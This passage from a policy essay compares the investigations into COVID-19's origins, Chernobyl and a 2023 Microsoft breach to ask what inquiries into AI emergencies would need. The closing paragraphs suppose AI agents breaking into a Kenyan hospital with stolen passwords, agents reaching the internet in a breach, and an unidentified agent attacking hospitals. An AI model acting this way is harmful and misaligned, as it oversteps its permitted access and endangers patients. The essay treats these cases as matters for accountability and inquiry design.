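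On the day of publication, 30 March 2021, 14 governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, jointly complained that the experts had lacked access to complete, original data and samples. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the assessment of a possible laboratory accident had not been extensive enough and that every hypothesis remained open. In July, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included laboratory audits.

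WHO then set up a permanent body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In its report of June 2025, SAGO named three kinds of information that it had requested and China had not supplied:

- hundreds of virus sequences from people infected early in the pandemic
- more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets
- information on the work and biosafety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

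SAGO concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident. Not all members accepted the report; one resigned that week, and three others asked for their names to be removed.

Governments had meanwhile reached their own conclusions. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin, and the Chinese government issued a paper arguing that investigators should look in the United States. Tedros appealed to China and any other country with relevant information to share it.

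Some evidence reached outsiders by accident. In 2020 an American archive deleted early virus sequences at the request of the Wuhan researchers who had submitted them. In 2021 the biologist Jesse Bloom recovered copies from Google's cloud storage and reconstructed 13 partial sequences. In 2023 foreign scientists noticed data from the Huanan market that Chinese researchers had briefly posted online. Some swabs contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This proved that the animals had been at the market, but not that they had been infected. Copies held abroad helped here and might help in an AI emergency, but only with records that someone had already sent there.

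We can't tell from China's refusals which explanation is true. A government might withhold laboratory records because they were incriminating, because they contained unrelated secrets, or because it expected hostile readers to misuse them. An animal origin would also have embarrassed officials who had allowed the wildlife trade. In terms of the repeated game between two AI powers, China could have lost far more by disclosing its records than it would ever gain from seeing other countries' records.

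Even full cooperation might not have settled the matter. Nearly fifty years after discovering the Ebola virus, scientists have still not confirmed which animal carries it between outbreaks. But cooperation would have allowed SAGO to test the laboratory theory and given other governments less reason to dismiss its conclusions.

### How much three cases can prove

The table sets the three cases against the six supports of an air crash inquiry.

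| | Microsoft, 2023 | Chernobyl, 1986 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Wreckage or recorders** | Partial logs and no physical debris | Yes, but under Soviet control | Mostly gone or withheld |
| **2. A known place and time** | Approximate dates, with victims in many countries | Yes | City known, first infection unknown |
| **3. A mature science of failure** | Largely | Yes | Largely |
| **4. A common wish to find the cause** | Among the victims and Microsoft, but not the attackers | Partial, because the truth embarrassed the reactor's designers | Weak, especially about laboratories |
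| **5. Few makers and standard designs** | Yes, one company ran the service | Yes, but only in the Soviet Union | Does not apply |
| **6. State secrets kept out** | No, but US agencies cooperated | No | No |
| **Did investigators find the cause?** | How the hackers got in, but not how they stole the key | Partly in 1986 and largely by 1992 | No |
| **Did others believe them?** | Mostly | Yes in 1986, although the account was seriously incomplete | Many governments did not |

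These three famous cases were chosen because they lacked some of aviation's supports, so they can't show how often such inquiries fail. With six supports and three cases, several explanations will also fit the results equally well. The COVID-19 investigators, for instance, lacked both an infected animal and a willing state, so nobody can say how much each absence contributed to the failure.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. The Microsoft inquiry shows that investigators can make useful recommendations without physical wreckage or even a complete explanation, and Chernobyl shows that a known site, good physics and a persuasive report are not always enough.

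Chernobyl also comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same advisory group explained the accident twice, with much better access to Soviet information the second time. Six years of further study helped too, but the most important addition was a fault that Soviet engineers had known about since 1983. Chernobyl is therefore the best evidence of the three cases that findings can change when whoever holds the information is willing to disclose it.

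The closest AI equivalent to the Microsoft case is an attack by a hosted model whose developer cooperates but has lost the earliest logs. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, investigators could have recommended closing the agents' route to the internet even without a record of the agents' first messages.

An AI emergency would resemble Chernobyl if the developer and its government gave a detailed, convincing account that blamed the customer. In the Kenyan hospital example, the Canadian developer might point to the Brazilian supplier's careless instructions and leave out an internal warning that its model had used stolen passwords in training. Unlike the experts in Vienna, who couldn't restart the reactor, Kenya could rerun the model with better instructions, if it had access, and see whether the agent still broke in.

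The COVID-19 case most resembles an AI emergency in which an unidentified agent attacks hospitals and two rival states suspect each other's laboratories. Criminals using an open-weight model might be responsible, but investigators could not rule out a secret prototype without records from both countries. If either country refused to share its records, its rival would probably treat the refusal as a confession, and the hospitals would still not know who was responsible.
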